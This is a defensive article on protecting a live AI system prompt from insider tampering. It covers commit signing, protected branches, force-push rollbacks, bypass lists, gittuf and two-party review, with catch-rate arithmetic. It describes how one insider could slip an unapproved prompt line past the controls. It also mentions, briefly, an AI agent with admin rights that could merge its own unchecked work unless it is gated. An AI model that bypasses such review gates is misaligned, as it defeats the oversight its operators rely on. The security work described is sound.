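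Gitsign, part of the open-source Sigstore project, lets engineers sign commits without long-lived keys. According to Sigstore's *Gitsign*, when an engineer signs a commit, a browser window opens and she logs in with an identity provider. A certificate service checks the identity token from that login and issues a short-lived certificate. Her computer signs the commit, and a public log called Rekor stores the details. Anyone who checks the signature after the certificate has expired can use the log to confirm that it was valid when she signed. In Sigstore's example, the result shows an email address, which is easier for an investigator to read than a key number.

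GitHub shows gitsign commits as Unverified, according to Sigstore's undated *Gitsign FAQ*, because it doesn't recognise Sigstore's certificate authority and treats the short-lived certificates as expired. A company using gitsign with GitHub therefore has to check the signatures itself, for example before each build. It may also prefer to run its own certificate service and log, which gitsign's settings allow, to keep employees' email addresses out of a public record.

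| Method | Where the secret key is | Who vouches for the signer | Main weakness against an insider |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPG | Usually a file on the laptop | The account where she registered it | Anyone who can log in to the account can register another key |
| SSH | Usually a file on the laptop | The same | The same, and one stolen key may allow both uploading and signing |
| S/MIME | Laptop or device | The authority that issued the certificate | Staff who issue certificates can make one in a colleague's name |
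| GPG or SSH on a hardware key | Inside the device | The account where she registered it | As for GPG, although nobody can copy the existing key |
| Gitsign | On the laptop, briefly | The identity provider, at each signing | Whoever controls the login can sign at once |

### What a signature leaves open

A valid signature does not show that the key's owner read the change. Git can sign every commit automatically, and Sigstore's instructions include that setting, so engineers often sign without thinking about it. An engineer may sign forty files after looking at two, or sign changes an AI agent made under her name.

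A malicious employee can also sign her own sabotage correctly. The signature makes the act harder to deny, which may deter her and will help investigators. She can still claim that somebody else had her key or that malicious software changed the file before she signed it. The second claim is hard to dismiss, because the laptop sends the signing device a hash, and if the device has no screen, she cannot see what she is approving. If the disputed ByteDance code had carried the intern's signature, the dispute would not necessarily have ended, but it would have been about his computer rather than his account.

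Companies reduce this uncertainty by managing the laptops, keeping records of what ran on them, and having important builds start from the copy on the server. A reviewer who reads that copy on another machine may also catch an edit made on the author's laptop without the author's knowledge.

### Merges on the website and revoked keys

Merging through GitHub often puts a commit without the author's signature on the official branch, even when nobody has tampered with the code. When somebody presses the merge button, GitHub creates the merge commit on its own servers and signs it with its own key, because it doesn't have the employee's private key. The label then shows that GitHub made the commit at the request of a logged-in user. The author's original commits remain in the history with their signatures. If the team instead squashes the branch into a single commit, GitHub creates a new commit,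 and the author's signatures remain only on the original branch.

Another merge option, rebasing, copies each commit onto the end of the main branch. Each copy has a new parent, so the original signature is no longer valid. GitHub leaves the copies unsigned and unverified because it regards their content as someone else's. An engineer who wants her commits to stay signed can rebase on her own computer, sign them again and upload the result. GitHub is stricter with bots, verifying their commits only if the request contains no custom author or committer. This prevents a bot from getting a Verified label on a commit in an employee's name.

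An investigator who finds GitHub's signature on a merge has to check GitHub's log to see who merged the change. For a prompt change, the log may be better evidence than a personal signature, because it also records the approval.

If revoking a key invalidated every signature made with it, years of legitimate commits would become Unverified whenever an employee left or lost a key. To prevent this, GitHub introduced a permanent verification record in November 2024 (*Persistent commit signature verification now in public preview*). GitHub checks the signature when the commit arrives, stores the result with the time, and doesn't check again, so the commit stays Verified even if the owner later revokes the key or leaves the organisation.

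This keeps the history stable, but if a thief copies a key on Monday and the company revokes it on Friday, everything he signed and uploaded in between also stays Verified. The company has to find and re-review every commit signed with the key since it was last known to be safe. It should search by the time of GitHub's check, because the thief can put any date in the commit itself. For commits older than the feature, the stored time may be much later than the signing, because GitHub creates their records only when it next checks them. A checker outside GitHub that uses current lists of revoked keys may reject a commit that GitHub still marks Verified.

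### One person with two accounts

Two-party approval means that a change takes effect only after an authorised person other than its author approves it. The code host can't observe people, so it checks that the approval came from a different account. W3C's definition of a user account explicitly allows one person to have access to several accounts and several people to share one. If the engineer who edits the prompt can also log in as her reviewer, she can approve her own change, and the record will look like any other approval.

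GitHub's one-to-one link between accounts and external identities stops an insider from using one identity for two accounts. It gives no protection if she controls two identities, and some staff are well placed to get a second. Identity administrators can usually reset a colleague's login, enrol a new device for it, or create an identity for an employee who doesn't exist. Help-desk staff can often reset logins and enrol devices too, because people lose their keys. Where new accounts are created automatically from the personnel database, anyone who can add a person there can also get an account. At the code host, an administrator can unlink an identity from one account so that its owner can link it to another. Any count of the people who can change the service alone should include all of these staff.

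A stronger login device does little about this, because the administrator can enrol a genuine device of his own for the colleague's account. The site may not detect that one device serves both accounts, because a WebAuthn device keeps a separate key pair for each account and the usual form of attestation identifies only the model or production batch.

Signatures help somewhat more, depending on the method. With gitsign, anyone who controls the colleague's identity can immediately sign in her name. The administrator can't use a long-lived key kept on her own device, but he could add another key to her GitHub account, and GitHub would then mark his signatures as Verified. A company can prevent this by checking commits against its own list of accepted signing keys, which no identity administrator can edit alone. He could still approve changes as her, because a GitHub reviewer approves a change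 by clicking in a logged-in session, without signing anything with her own key.

Many companies would start by barring identity administrators from proposing or approving changes. That removes the combination of powers that is easiest to abuse, but an administrator with no repository access could still take over two colleagues' accounts, using one to propose a change and the other to approve it. The company also needs a second administrator to confirm every login reset, new device and new identity. Its software must enforce that confirmation, and neither administrator must be able to reset the other's login alone.

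In case that fails, the company can suspend an account's approval rights for a few days after a reset or a new enrolment, and notify the employee and her manager through a channel that the administrator doesn't control. Notices about added devices are especially important, because an employee will complain if her key stops working but may not notice for months that someone has added a second device to her account.

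Some measures make resets rarer or harder to fake. An employee who gets two hardware keys when she is hired will seldom need the help desk if she loses one. If she does need a replacement, she can collect it in person from someone who knows her. Where the device and browser support it, WebAuthn's enterprise attestation can also identify the individual device. The company can then check each device against its record of who received it, and look for any device registered to two accounts. It can also check its accounts against the payroll to find identities that belong to nobody.

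The remaining traces are in the logs, which should go to a store that identity administrators cannot alter. Approvals made soon after an account reset are worth checking, as are changes whose author and reviewer used the same laptop. Neither proves misconduct, since colleagues do lose keys and share machines. These precautions are most inconvenient when an on-call engineer loses her key in the middle of the night, but if one administrator can reset her access alone, that administrator can also impersonate her.

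## Protected branches and no-force merging

A company that can tie every commit to a person still has to control which commits go into the main branch. Anyone who can freely move that branch's pointer can remove an approved change without forging anything. Code hosts therefore let a company make main a protected branch, which people can change only under set rules. The server enforces the rules when an upload or merge arrives, so an employee can't bypass them by changing the software on her laptop.

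### An ordinary push and a force push

Suppose main holds four signed commits. C0 is the first version of the prompt, C1 sets the 200-word limit, C2 adds an instruction to answer in the user's language, and C3 adds one to treat the company's owner like any other public figure. In the drawing, each arrow runs from a commit to its parent, and the last two lines show alternative next steps.

```
Start            C0 <- C1 <- C2 <- C3            main = C3
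Ordinary push    C0 <- C1 <- C2 <- C3 <- C4      main = C4
Force push       C0 <- C1 <- C2                  main = C2
```

In an ordinary push, an engineer uploads C4, which changes 200 to 100. The server checks that C3 is an ancestor of C4 and moves main forward to C4. If a colleague has pushed another commit in the meantime, the check fails, and the engineer has to merge the two changes before pushing again. A force push skips this check. In this example, it moves main back to C2, and the next build produces a prompt without the line about the owner.

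A reviewer who opens main afterwards sees three commits with valid signatures and correct parents, and no sign of a gap. The page where a colleague approved C3 still shows it as merged. To discover that C3 is missing, an auditor would have to compare approved changes with the branch, or find C3's ID in the host's log or an old build record. Anyone who had downloaded C3 still has a copy. Git reports a forced update when they next fetch the branch, but the message is easy to miss.

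Removing C2 while keeping C3 would leave more traces, because C3 would need a new parent and its author's signature would no longer fit.

### Why signatures don't protect the pointer

The pointer is a small file containing one commit's ID. The commit's signature doesn't cover that file, and no other signature does. Torres (2015), in *[RFC] Malicously tampering git metadata?*, warned Git's developers that its users could therefore miss security fixes or merge vulnerable code even if everyone signed every commit. In a 2016 USENIX Security paper, *On omitting commits and committing omissions*, Torres-Arias, Ammula and colleagues worked out the consequences and confirmed them on a standard Git server, GitHub and GitLab.

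They call the force push above a rollback. They also describe a branch teleport, in which main is made to point to a signed commit from an experimental branch. In their example, another developer then fetches main, merges his own work with it and uploads the result, unknowingly making the untested code part of the official history. Tags, the fixed names that teams give to releases, have the same weakness. If the name of release 1.1 points to the signed tag for release 1.0, Git's signature check still succeeds, and an automated system could install the old version.

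The paper includes malicious developers among the possible attackers and notes that they can do much of this without using their signing keys. Writing the branch's name into each commit would not solve the problem, because C2 was once on main.

### Two meanings of "force"

No-force merging rules out rewriting history, as in the example, and merging a change that hasn't met its requirements, such as when an administrator merges it despite a failed test or without any approval. A ban on force pushes doesn't prevent the second act, because that merge adds a normal commit to the end of main.

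GitHub's *Protected branches and required status checks* introduced the ban on force pushes to prevent accidents, such as someone force pushing to the wrong branch and overwriting a colleague's work. The ban also has a security purpose, since a force push can point a branch to commits that nobody approved.

### What the server can require

GitHub has an older system of branch protection rules and a newer one called rulesets. Several rulesets can cover the same branch, and according to GitHub's *About rulesets*, the strictest version of each requirement applies. If one ruleset requires two reviews and another requires three, the branch needs three.

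GitHub blocks force pushes and deletions by default in both systems. The ban on deletion matters because an engineer could otherwise delete main and recreate it at C2, which would have the same effect as the force push. With both bans on, an engineer who wants to undo C3 has to add a new commit that reverses it, and that commit stays in the history.

A **pull request** is GitHub's name for a request to merge. A company can set a rule that requires one, but according to GitHub's *Available rules for rulesets*, nobody has to approve the request unless the company also sets a required number of approvals.

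The company must then decide what happens if the author adds a commit after a colleague has approved the change. GitHub can cancel the approval if the proposed change no longer matches what the reviewer saw, or it can only require approval from someone other than the last person to upload. GitHub recommends cancelling if the company fears that people will add unapproved content to approved requests. With either setting, GitHub also rejects a merge commit created on someone's own computer unless its contents exactly match the merge GitHub would have made. This is useful because a merge commit can contain text that was in neither branch.

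A reviewer's request for changes also needs protection. By default, anyone with write access can dismiss it, but the company can restrict dismissal to named people.

Required checks block a merge until the chosen tests pass. But any person or program with write access can set the result of any check, so an author could mark her own change as passing. The company can prevent this by accepting results only from one named app.

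Two approved edits can also clash without touching the same line, for example if one limits answers to 100 words and the other requires a 120-word legal notice. GitHub's strict setting requires a branch to be up to date with main before it merges, so the tests run on the combined text. On a busy repository, engineers would have to update and retest their branches constantly. A merge queue automates this by taking approved changes in order, combining each with main and the changes ahead of it, running the checks on the result and merging only what passes.

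Requiring signed commits would not have prevented the rollback, which added no commits. The rule also works best with ordinary merge commits, because on GitHub's website only a pull request's author can squash it into a protected branch, and rebasing there produces unsigned copies of the commits.

The older branch protection rules exempt repository administrators by default, according to GitHub's *About protected branches*. They also exempt custom roles that have the bypass permission GitHub introduced in August 2022. A company can apply the rules to both groups by turning on the setting that GitHub's *Bypass branch protections with a new permission* (2022) calls "Do not allow bypassing the above settings". Rulesets apply to administrators unless somebody adds them to a bypass list. Under both systems, an administrator who is subject to a rule may still be able to edit it.

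### A rule set for the system prompt

The settings below would suit a repository that holds a live service's system prompt.

| Setting | Reason | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Set the rules for the whole organisation, covering main and all release branches | Repository administrators can't edit them from the repository's settings | A repository administrator suspends review for a minute |
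| Block force pushes and deletions | Approved lines stay in the history | Someone removes C3 unnoticed |
| Block changes to release tags | The release tool may find a version by its tag | The newest release name leads to an old prompt |
| Require a pull request and approval by the team responsible for the prompt | The author can't put her own wording live | An employee adds a line without asking anyone |
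| Cancel approvals when the change differs, and restrict who can dismiss objections | An approval covers only the text the reviewer read | The author adds a sentence after approval |
| Require prompt tests, with results only from the testing app | Others with write access can't report a pass | A failed test appears as passed |
| Require up-to-date branches or a merge queue | Tests run on the text that users will get | Two harmless edits clash |
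| Require signed commits and allow only merge commits | The authors' signatures survive the merge | A commit signed with an unregistered key reaches main |
| Leave the bypass list empty | Anyone on it is an exception to the rules above | An administrator merges despite a failed test |

The UK Health Security Agency's *Branch protection rules* make most of the same settings compulsory for its own software, including at least one approval and the cancelling of outdated approvals. The agency only recommends signed commits and leaves approval by a file's designated owners optional. Those choices are sensible for an organisation with many kinds of repository, but a prompt repository is small and one sentence in it can alter millions of answers, so the extra delay from requiring both is minor by comparison. The agency also requires automated scanning for security flaws in code, which would find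 little in a page of English instructions.

An empty bypass list leaves the company without a quick way through during an outage, so it needs a separate procedure for emergencies.

### Who can still get round the rules

A ruleset's bypass list sets who can bypass its rules. According to GitHub's *Creating rulesets for a repository*, the list can include administrators, teams, apps and even everyone with the write role, which most developers have. An ordinary bypass leaves prominent entries in the audit log. A company can also require people to open a pull request to bypass the rules, which still lets them merge against the rules but leaves a clear trail.

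In September 2025 GitHub added an "exempt" setting that lets an account skip the rules silently, which leaves much less evidence than an ordinary bypass. GitHub's *New ruleset bypass type* (2025) describes the setting and recommends it for trusted automation and large migrations. The prompt repository should have no exempt accounts. To find changes made through one, an auditor can look for commits on main that don't belong to an approved pull request.

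For other bypasses, the company should send the log entries to someone who isn't on the list. Since March 2023, GitHub has also displayed the bypassed rules after an upload (GitHub, *Info messages for bypassing branch protections in Git*, 2023), but only to the person who made the upload.

**Automation accounts.** Suppliers sometimes ask customers to let their apps bypass branch protections. Mintlify hosts software documentation, and its guide *Configure automerge* tells customers to add its app to the bypass list of every ruleset on the branch they deploy, so that the app can merge without review or checks. That may be acceptable for help pages, but if the same repository held the system prompt, anyone who could control the app's edits could change the prompt. Such a change would show up as a merge by the app with no human approval. To prevent this, the AI developer can move the documentation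 to a separate repository, or let the app propose changes and have people merge them.

Stricter designs give the automated account no direct access to the repository. *TLA-Verus* (2026) describes an AI agent that writes proofs about software. Such an agent normally has administrator rights on its computer and could merge its own unchecked work. The designers routed all the agent's requests through a separate gatekeeper account that accepts only eight commands, and the system records any refused uploads.

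An insider can bypass the rules on main if the release tool also accepts an unprotected branch. A naming pattern can leave such a branch open by mistake. On GitHub, the pattern `release/*` covers `release/june` but not `release/eu/june`, whereas `release/**/*` covers both. Signs of a bypass include a deployment record with an unfamiliar branch name or a commit that is not on main. The best fix is a release tool that accepts only commits from main. An auditor can also look up which GitHub rules apply to any branch name, including one that doesn't exist yet, to check every name the tool would accept.

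**Edits to the rules.** An administrator can switch a rule off, merge a change and switch the rule back on, leaving the settings exactly as they were. Yelgundhalli, Zielinski and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Trust in Forge-Based Git Security*, blame this on a design that lets each privileged user change the rules alone, and add that code hosts offer no way to require several administrators to agree. Organisation-wide rulesets reduce the number of people who can do this, because nobody can edit them from within a repository (GitHub, *Managing rulesets for a repository*), but organisation owners still can.

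An administrator who turns off a branch's protection rules, merges a change, and turns the rules back on leaves a log entry before and after the merge. An outside program can compare the active rules with an approved copy. It needs only read access, so its operator doesn't have to be an administrator. A check every ten minutes could miss rules that were off for two, so the program should also react to each rule change in the log.

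All these checks rely on the host's records. Yelgundhalli and colleagues object that users can't verify the log themselves, and that whoever controls the server could drop or reorder log entries. This is a particular concern for a company that runs its own server, because the people who control it are employees.

### A signed record of branch positions

Torres-Arias and colleagues proposed a log that the server can store but can't forge. When a developer uploads to a branch, her computer adds a signed entry with the branch's name, the commit it now points to and a hash of the previous entry. In the example, the last entry would record main at C3, so if the server then offered C2, her colleagues' computers would report a mismatch between the branch and the log. Each download also leaves a random number that the next upload's entry must include, so the server can't secretly give one developer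 an outdated version for a while.

The log gives full protection only if every developer uses it. Commits by developers who don't are exposed until a colleague next adds an entry. The design also assumes that an insider would be unwilling to sign her own tampering. An employee who didn't mind could sign an entry that moves main back to C2, and the log would identify her but not prevent the change.

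The open-source tool gittuf, which Yelgundhalli and colleagues present, adds rules about whose signatures count. It stores the rules in the repository as signed files, along with the log. In the paper's example, a change to the main branch needs approval from two of three named developers, and a change to the main rules needs signatures from two of three separate keys. An approval is a signed statement that names the branch, its current commit and a hash of its contents after the change, so nobody can reuse an old approval to return the branch to an earlier state. Legitimate force pushes remain possible, but gittuf marks the replaced entry as revoked and keeps it in the log.

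Each developer's computer checks the log and the rules when it exchanges changes with the server. If it finds an unauthorised upload, the developer can revoke the entry and restore the last valid contents with a new commit. By then the server has accepted the bad change, so an AI company would want its build system to run the same check and stop the build if the check fails.

The paper examines seven past attacks and concludes that gittuf would have protected against all of them. This conclusion is based on gittuf's design and was not tested in a trial. The paper's account of the forged PHP commits also repeats the abandoned theory of a server break-in. The conclusion probably still holds in that case, because a forger with only passwords would have lacked the developers' signing keys. In measurements on the repositories of Git and Kubernetes, a large project for running software on many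 servers, gittuf increased storage by less than 4%. With rules for both branches and files, checking 1,000 Kubernetes uploads took nearly seven minutes. A prompt repository would have far fewer uploads to check.

Some weaknesses remain. If enough owners collude, they can still relax the rules, though everyone would see the change. New users need a safe way to obtain the first set of keys. The server still decides who can upload.

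The tool is usable but young. The Open Source Security Foundation announced in *From Sandbox to Incubating* (June 2025) that it had promoted gittuf from its earliest project stage and that the software had recently reached beta. Bloomberg was piloting gittuf on its own server that year, but the paper leaves the pilot's lessons for later work. Version 0.14.1 reached the testing edition of Debian Linux in June 2026, according to Debian's *News for package gittuf*.

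A month earlier, Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-44544* (2026) had described a serious flaw in gittuf versions before 0.14.0. Anyone who could write to the log could return the rules to an older version, provided its signatures were still valid under the current owners' keys. The log is meant to expose this kind of rollback. OSV's *CVE-2026-44544* explains that gittuf checked for enough valid signatures, which the old rules had. A company could reasonably try gittuf on its prompt repository now, but it should keep the host's rules on.

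*Building a Secure Software Supply Chain with GNU Guix* (2022) describes a narrower alternative, in which the software distribution Guix checks commits without trusting the host. Guix compares each commit's signature with a list of authorised keys stored in the parent commit, but it keeps no log of branch positions and has no rules for particular branches or files. A company can also build a simple position check into its release tool. The tool records the ID of each commit it deploys in a store that repository administrators can't edit, and refuses any later commit that doesn't descend from the last one deployed. That would catch the return to C2, but not an unapproved C4.

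## Approval by a second person

The rules on a protected branch are most effective against a lone insider when they require two-party approval, which means that two distinct, trusted people must agree to the final version of a change. Usually one is the author, who agrees by proposing the change, and the other is a colleague who reviews it. The engineer who wants to cut the chatbot's answers from 200 words to 100 needs a trusted colleague to approve the exact text that will go live.

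### The rule in the SLSA source track

SLSA's *Source* currently requires changes to a protected branch to be "agreed to by two or more trusted persons prior to submission". A trusted person is a human whom the organisation has authorised to propose and approve changes. A change meets the requirement if its uploader and one reviewer are both trusted, or if two trusted reviewers approve it. The second option suits changes from people without approval rights, such as some contractors. A company that normally asks for one approval should ask for two on these changes, because otherwise only one trusted person will have agreed to them.

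Two-party review is the highest of the source track's four levels.

| Level | Main requirement | Effect on an insider |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Keep the source in a version control system | Every version has a fixed identity, but one person can still change anything |
| 2 | Preserve the branch's history and issue a signed record of each new version | An insider can't quietly erase a change, and the record shows which account made it |
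| 3 | Enforce the organisation's own rules on chosen branches | An insider can't skip the tests or other checks the company has set |
| 4 | Require two trusted people to agree to every change | An insider without administrator powers can't change the branch alone |

The list of levels that a code host can certify in its signed summaries stops at level 3, probably by mistake. This could make it hard for customers to check a claim of level 4 automatically.

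A level applies only from the version at which the company starts claiming it. If somebody slipped a line into the prompt before then, the line stays there and the claim doesn't cover it, so two people should read the whole prompt when the rule begins. The company also has to enforce the rule continuously. If an administrator suspends review and adds a commit, the claim lapses and the company has to restart it from a later version.

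Requiring two people is a compromise, because a company's intentions are hard to define. SLSA's *Source integrity threats*, an earlier draft, calls two trusted persons a "proxy" for those intentions. The proxy fails when two colleagues agree on something the company would have refused.

Anthropic wrote in 2023 that two-party control was necessary for every system used to develop, train, host and deploy frontier models, and compared it to a vault that opens only with two people's keys. In its main example, a coworker grants an employee temporary access without seeing what the employee will change. That may be the best available arrangement for repairing a server or handling model weights, but a prompt is short enough for the second person to approve its exact wording.

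### Tying the approval to the text

The author of a change must not be able to approve it, and a reviewer who edits the change must not be able to approve his own edits. Suppose a reviewer adds a sentence to a colleague's change and then approves it. Two people took part, but only the reviewer has agreed to the new sentence. GitHub has an optional rule that ignores approval from the last person to upload. This prevents the problem unless the author then uploads a small correction without noticing the added sentence. The reviewer is no longer the last uploader, so if he approves again, his approval counts.

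GitLab, a rival code host, has a stricter option that lets a company bar everyone who added commits to a merge request from approving it, according to GitLab's *Merge request approval settings*. The company should also lock the approval rules, because authors can otherwise edit the rules on their own requests, according to GitLab's *Edit merge request approval settings*. A company that runs its own copy of GitLab can lock the rules for the whole installation. Project maintainers then can't relax them, according to GitLab's *Merge request approvals*.

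New edits should also cancel old approvals. An early draft of the SLSA specification left this out on the grounds that it would reduce productivity too much, but version 1.2 requires it at level 4. The loss is small for a system prompt, since a colleague can reread one page in a few minutes.

The server must also merge exactly what the reviewer approved. GitHub had several gaps here until June 2023, which GitHub's *Security enhancements to required approvals on pull requests* (2023) describes:

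- The server accepted a merge commit built on a developer's own computer if it had the right parents, whatever text it contained.
- An approval could survive a change in the merge base, the closest common ancestor of the two branches. The reviewer had therefore compared the new text with a different starting point.
- GitHub added up approvals from separate requests that pointed to the same commit and targeted the same branch. A merge could go through although no single request had enough approvals.

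GitHub closed all three. Auditors can rely less on approvals of merges made before then than on approvals of later ones.

An approval also covers only the setting it was given for. If a colleague approved an experimental prompt for an internal test bot, SLSA's rule requires a new approval before anyone moves the prompt to the public service.

In a busy repository, it is hard to approve the final version in advance. In an example from SLSA, a team merges 60 changes an hour, so its main branch is stable for only about a minute at a time, too short for anyone to review the combined result. SLSA accepts an automatic merge of approved changes if the host issues a signed statement that the result contains those changes and nothing else. When a prompt repository gets only a few edits a week, the reviewer can read the combined text instead.

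Ordinary merge commits create another difficulty because they bring every intermediate commit from the author's branch into the history of main. If one commit adds a bad line and the next removes it, a reviewer who looks only at the overall difference will see neither change. SLSA suggests squashing each approved change into one new commit. On GitHub, squashing would discard the authors' signatures, which the settings recommended earlier for a prompt repository are meant to preserve. The company can keep the merge commits if its release tool deploys only versions that main has pointed to, which excludes the intermediate ones.

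### Named owners and exceptions

A plain two-party rule lets any colleague with approval rights approve a prompt change, even someone who has never worked on the prompt. On GitHub, a company can list the people or teams responsible for particular files in a file called CODEOWNERS, and administrators can require the owners' approval. According to GitHub's *About code owners*, anyone with write permission can edit that list. Two developers outside the prompt team could therefore agree to remove the team from it, so the list needs an owner too. Docs Like Code's *Protecting a Branch so Only the Docs Team Merges and Publishes* points to a Microsoft repository whose CODEOWNERS file names an administrative team as the owner of the file itself.

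When a change needs approval from several groups, SLSA lets one person who belongs to all of them approve for every group. A company that wants separate opinions from its prompt and safety teams should check that the same employee can't approve for both.

Exceptions to the rule need particular care when they might cover prompts. SLSA describes a company that exempts documentation from review and defines documentation as any file whose name ends in .md. Many teams also write prompts in Markdown, the simple text format that uses this ending. An exemption meant for help pages could therefore let one person change a highly influential prompt without review.

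SLSA's advice on robot accounts is not entirely consistent. Its source requirements let a company exempt a trusted robot, such as one that updates external software packages, from two-party review indefinitely. But its list of threats recommends two-person review even for a robot's changes. The definition of a trusted robot narrows this gap by requiring that no single person can influence the robot's identity or code. If one engineer could rewrite an exempt robot, she could use it to change the branch alone. The same question arises, on a larger scale, with AI agents that write or review changes.

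### What the reviewer of a prompt change should see

A one-line prompt edit, such as adding "Prefer sources that support the government", can pass every code test, because those tests check that the file loads, the program starts and the functions return the right results. The reviewer also needs the exact difference in text, the results of behaviour tests under the old and new prompts, and the author's stated purpose. For the change from 200 words to 100, the review page might look like this, with invented figures.

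| Item | What the page shows |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Phone users stop reading long answers, so halve the limit |
| Text | The old and new lines, marked within the complete prompt |
| Length | Average answer falls from 171 words to 92 |
| Accuracy | Correct answers fall from 88% to 85% |
| Sensitive subjects | 12 answers changed in substance, each printed beside the old one |
| Reach | All users of the phone app, from Tuesday |

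The reviewer may decide that shorter answers don't justify a three-point drop in accuracy. Anthropic accidentally made roughly that trade when it set a word limit for Claude Code in 2026, because its first tests missed the drop.

The reviewer can compare the stated purpose of a change with its text. If a request to change the length of the model's answers also added a sentence about which news sources to trust, the reviewer could object without running a test, because that sentence has nothing to do with length. SLSA recommends keeping the description and discussion with the change and preventing anyone from editing them after the merge. An investigator can then see what the author told the reviewer.

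The approval page should show the whole prompt, because a sentence that looks harmless can change the meaning of another sentence three paragraphs earlier. It should also mark invisible characters, which a model may still process. If the service assembles its prompt from several files, the reviewer needs to see the assembled version.

Behaviour tests are better at finding broad effects than narrow ones. If a hidden instruction changes the answer to one question in 10,000, a random sample of 1,000 questions has about a 10% chance of including an affected question (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰). The company would need about 30,000 questions for a 95% chance, and somebody would still have to recognise the altered answer as wrong. The company can look for favouritism with fewer questions by testing chosen subjects, such as elections, its owner and its competitors. The person who wrote the change shouldn't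 choose all the questions, and people who edit prompts shouldn't know every question in the set. The test should also ask each question several times, because a model can answer the same question differently each time.

For narrow edits, reading the change is often more effective than testing the chatbot's behaviour. The February 2025 instruction in Grok's prompt named Musk and Trump, so a reviewer could have questioned it without a test. The line blamed for Grok's antisemitic posts that July looked like a remark about tone, so tests would have been more useful there.

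Changes to settings are harder to judge by reading. Replacing "high" with "medium" changes only one word, but the reviewer has to know what the setting controls and which users it affects. If staff edit live settings through a web form, the form should show that information and hold the change until a second person approves it.

### How often reviewers notice deliberate harm

The best-known experiment targeted the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, and caused an outcry in 2021. In *On the Feasibility of Stealthily Introducing Vulnerabilities in Open-Source Software*, Wu and Lu of the University of Minnesota describe three patches that they emailed to the kernel's maintainers from a random Gmail account. Each patch changed fewer than five lines and fixed a real but minor fault, such as a missing error message, but would also have created a use-after-free bug, in which a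 program keeps using memory it has already released. The researchers called such patches "hypocrite commits". One researcher chose the three cases in under a week, using software that searched the kernel for suitable places.

Wu and Lu report that they waited for a maintainer to say that a patch looked good, then revealed the flaw and supplied a correct fix. They say none of the flawed patches entered the kernel. SLSA's *Supply chain threats* says two-person review caught most, but not all, of the vulnerabilities. That is hard to reconcile with the paper, in which the researchers themselves warned the maintainers in all three cases. Derek Jones, who blogs about research on software engineering, objects that three patches are too few for meaningful statistics. The experiment supports the claim that a stranger can get a small, harmful patch past a competent reviewer, but it doesn't show how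 often this would happen.

The percentages often associated with the study come from a separate part of it. Wu and Lu collected past use-after-free bugs from January 2015 to August 2020 and divided them into those that maintainers caught in review and those that reached the kernel. They calculated:

catch rate = caught ÷ (caught + missed)

Maintainers caught 56.6% of the baseline cases, 42.0% of the bugs in code that runs only after an error, and 19.4% of those involving concurrency, where several parts of the program run at once and the order of events matters. These bugs were mostly or entirely honest mistakes, so the figures measure how hard certain flaws are to spot and are weak evidence of how well maintainers would spot malice. Wu and Lu treat the figures as upper bounds because some of the bugs that got through remain undiscovered. But their count may omit bugs that a reviewer stopped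 without leaving a clear record, which would make the true rate higher.

A single added line of code can create a serious flaw. In one historical example, a Linux patch added a routine line to release memory after an error. The program already released that memory elsewhere, so it now did so twice. The flaw stayed in Linux for five years.

Catch rates from Linux kernel review do not carry over to a company's review of prompts, because both the reviewers and the material differ. A company's reviewers know the author, who has a job to lose, but knowing her may also make them trust her more than kernel maintainers trust an unknown Gmail user. A reviewer can understand every word of a prompt, unlike kernel code, but neither she nor the author can predict all its effects.

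Researchers later ran experiments to learn why reviewers miss flaws. In *Less is More*, Braz and Aeberhard (2022) ran an online experiment with 150 participants, 71% of whom reported at least three years of professional development experience. Asking participants to focus on security made them eight times as likely to detect a vulnerability. Adding a checklist, even one tailored to the flaw, did not significantly improve detection further. If the eightfold figure compares probabilities, at most one in eight people found the flaw without the instruction, but that share may have been higher if the figure is a ratio of odds, which is common in this kind of analysis.

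This suggests that AI developers could easily add a question to each request for a prompt change, asking the reviewer how the edit could mislead users or favour somebody. The effect might fade once reviewers had seen the same question hundreds of times, and a single online exercise can't rule that out.

Opinions differ on the value of manual review. *Software Security during Modern Code Review* (2022) cites the security organisation OWASP, which calls security review probably the single most effective way to find security bugs early. It also cites an earlier study by Edmundson and colleagues, who considered manual review expensive and possibly impractical because finding one vulnerability can take several people. Both can be right, since review may find more bugs than the alternatives and still miss many.

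ITPro's *Security researchers criticised for project that deliberately added vulnerabilities to Linux* reported that the kernel project had permanently banned the University of Minnesota from contributing because of the study. The university suspended the research, according to Dark Reading's *University suspends project after researchers submitted vulnerable Linux patches*. An AI company can test its own reviewers by planting harmless edits, but it should first tell staff that it does this occasionally. A separate team must also be ready to stop any test edit that a reviewer approves.

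### The arithmetic of extra reviewers

The following calculation is illustrative, since nobody has measured the rate for prompts. Suppose one reviewer notices a disguised change with probability p = 0.4. If n reviewers work independently, the probability that at least one notices it is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each reviewer independently catches 40% of malicious changes, two reviewers together catch 1 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.64, or 64%. The author doesn't count as a reviewer, so the usual rule of one author and one reviewer still catches only 40%.

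Assuming that the two reviewers work independently is optimistic. If the second reviewer sees that a respected colleague has already approved a change, she may only skim it. Suppose her colleague misses 60% of harmful changes and she catches only 20% of those. Together they catch 1 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 52%.

Two careful reviewers can also miss the same change, because some changes are better disguised than others. Suppose each reviewer notices 70% of crude disguises and 10% of clever ones, and half of all disguised changes are crude. One reviewer catches 40% of disguised changes on average. Two reviewers catch 91% of the crude ones but only 19% of the clever ones, or 55% overall.

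| Reviewers besides the author | Fully independent | Later reviewers trust the first | Half crude, half clever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 64% | 52% | 55% |
| 3 | 78% | 62% | 62% |
| 4 | 87% | 69% | 67% |

A capable insider would choose the clever disguise, so the relevant figure for two reviewers could be closer to 19% than to 55%. The company can reduce the overlap by giving the reviewers different work. One might compare the text with its stated purpose, while the other examines the test results without seeing the first reviewer's verdict.

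What happens after a bad edit is caught matters as much as how often reviewers catch one. Wu and Lu point out that a malicious contributor whose patch fails can just try another. With a 60% chance of getting each bad change past one reviewer, three attempts give a probability of 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%, that at least one gets through. An employee who faces an investigation after the first discovery can't keep trying. She has the same 60% chance of getting one bad edit through, but only a 22% chance of getting three through in a row. Reviewers should therefore report a suspicious edit instead of just asking the author to remove it.

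### Collusion, pressure and habit

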